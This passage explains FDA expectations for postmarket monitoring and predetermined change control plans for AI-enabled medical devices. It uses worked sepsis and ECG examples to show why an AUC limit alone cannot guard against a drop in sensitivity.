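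The measured performance of a sepsis model also depends on whether a study counts predictions or patients. The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, and many studies use only the highest score per patient. Suppose a model calculates a score every hour, and each score for a patient without sepsis has a 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold. Specificity per prediction is then 99.5%. Over a four-day stay with 96 scores, however, that patient has about a 38% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, so specificity per patient is only about 62%. Consecutive scores usually resemble each other, which makes the real gap smaller, but a monitoring report should still state whether its specificity is per prediction or per patient.

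### What the FDA expects after release

The first Epic model reached hospitals without FDA review, but review wouldn't necessarily have led to systematic checks afterward. In its 2025 draft, the FDA says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance as part of their quality system. Whether the sponsor has to show that plan to the FDA depends mainly on the route to market:

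| Route | Monitoring plan in the submission |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | Generally not required, unless a special control or particular circumstances call for one |
| De Novo | May be necessary to control the risks, and the FDA may then make it a special control |
| PMA | May be a condition of approval |

One sponsor's monitoring plan can become a requirement for its competitors. A sponsor may include a plan voluntarily in any submission. If the sponsor relies on monitoring to control a risk, for example by promising to detect problems with new ECG machines, the FDA's draft guidance recommends including the plan in the risk management file.

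After release, manufacturers must follow the quality system rules in 21 CFR part 820 and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions under part 803, whichever route they took to market. Part 806 covers reports of corrections and removals. These reports are a poor way to detect drift. If the ECG tool's sensitivity slips from 71% to 54%, each extra missed patient looks like an ordinary negative result, so the misses may go unnoticed and unreported.

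The draft suggests that a plan describe how the manufacturer will:

- collect and analyze data on changes in performance
- watch for possible causes, such as new patient groups, missing values or duplicate records
- correct problems promptly
- tell users what it has found

It doesn't specify how large a change should trigger action, so the sponsor has to choose. For calibration, the ECG tool's maker could investigate whenever the whole confidence interval for the observed-to-expected ratio falls outside 0.8 to 1.25. The example with more healthy patients would trigger this rule, since its ratio of 0.55 has an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.70.

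Frequent checks need to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, because more checks mean more chances of a false one. If a stable tool has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check by luck, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Sensitivity is expensive to monitor because hospitals normally scan only the patients the tool flags. Among 10,000 patients at release, the tool flags 2,500, of whom 500 are ill, and misses another 200 ill patients among the 7,500 it doesn't flag. Scanning a random tenth of the unflagged patients takes 750 extra scans and finds about 20 of the missed cases. This gives an estimated sensitivity of 71%, with an interval of about 62% to 79%. After the change in machines, the same sampling would give about 54%, with an interval of 46% to 63%, enough to show a decline. A single hospital may not be willing to pay for the extra scans,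 so the manufacturer would probably have to arrange them across several.

In a 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked how companies and hospitals now handle performance problems after release, including which measures they use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how users' behavior affects performance over time. The comment period ended on December 1, 2025. The FDA says the request is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any policy, so a sponsor can't treat its questions as FDA expectations.

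The FDA addressed monitoring again in August 2026 in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and comments closed on October 19. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests at intervals and having clinicians review a sample of outputs.

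This exchange makes sense only if the monitoring happens and can lead to a correction or withdrawal. Otherwise patients bear the extra uncertainty and get nothing in return. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but been reluctant to make them, and that some of the postmarket ideas may require new legal authority.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer that detects drift will often want to retrain its model. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, which could delay the update. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorized along with the original device. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a change consistent with an authorized plan doesn't need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement.

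The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final document from August 2025 that replaced a version from December 2024. Both recommend a plan with three parts. For the ECG tool, these might be:

- **Description of modifications:** The maker will retrain the model once a year on new recordings from the same types of ECG machine, and will release the same update to every hospital.
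- **Modification protocol:** The maker sets out how it will collect the data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed limits and install the update.
- **Impact assessment:** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

The 2024 text describes suitable changes in more detail. A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of ECG machine), and some changes for a specific group of patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the sponsor can test, so "We will improve the model as new data become available" would be too vague.

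Updates can be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. If they differ, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify a change. Local updates could be useful for a product like Sepsis ImmunoScore, which hospitals can't recalibrate locally. The FDA will also consider plans in which the software updates itself, but it advises sponsors to discuss them with the agency first and suggests limiting how far the software can change.

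If the sponsor departs from the plan, for example by using a different test from the one in the protocol, it will probably need a new submission before releasing the update. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

### Why a limit on the AUC isn't enough

Suppose the maker of the original ECG tool, which gives a score and uses a threshold of 50, writes two limits into its plan. For each retrained model, the lower 95% confidence limit must be at least 0.92 for the AUC and at least 80% for sensitivity at the threshold of 50. A year later, it tests the new model on 322 ill and 1,000 healthy patients who weren't in any earlier dataset:

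| | Limit | Authorized model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | At least 0.92 | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) |
| Sensitivity at 50 | At least 80% | 86.3% (82.2% to 89.7%) | 76.1% (71.1% to 80.4%) |
| Specificity at 50 | None | 90% | 96% |

The retrained model passes the AUC limit easily and ranks patients slightly better than the authorized model. But retraining lowered most of the scores. This doesn't affect the AUC, but it leaves more ill patients below 50, so the retrained model misses 77 of the 322 ill patients, compared with 44 for the authorized model. If the plan had contained only the AUC limit, the maker could have released this update without telling the FDA beforehand, and hospitals would have missed more ill patients.

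The maker might notice that at a threshold of 42, the new model would detect 284 of the 322 ill patients (88.2%) with a specificity of 90%. The maker can't switch to that threshold, because the plan doesn't list a new threshold among the permitted changes and the value was found by looking at the test results. A better plan would let the maker reset the threshold on tuning data after each retraining, and then test the model and its new threshold together on fresh patients.

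The two limits would not be enough, because a maker could meet the sensitivity limit by lowering the threshold until the tool flagged nearly everyone. The plan therefore also needs a limit on specificity. If the tool displays a predicted risk, the plan needs a limit on calibration too.

The limits should stay fixed from one update to the next. If the plan instead let each model be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, four updates could lower sensitivity from 86% to 78% without breaking the rule. Similarly, when another sponsor uses the device as a predicate in a 510(k), the law requires them to compare their device with the version that the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan, so they can't use a weaker, updated version as the standard.
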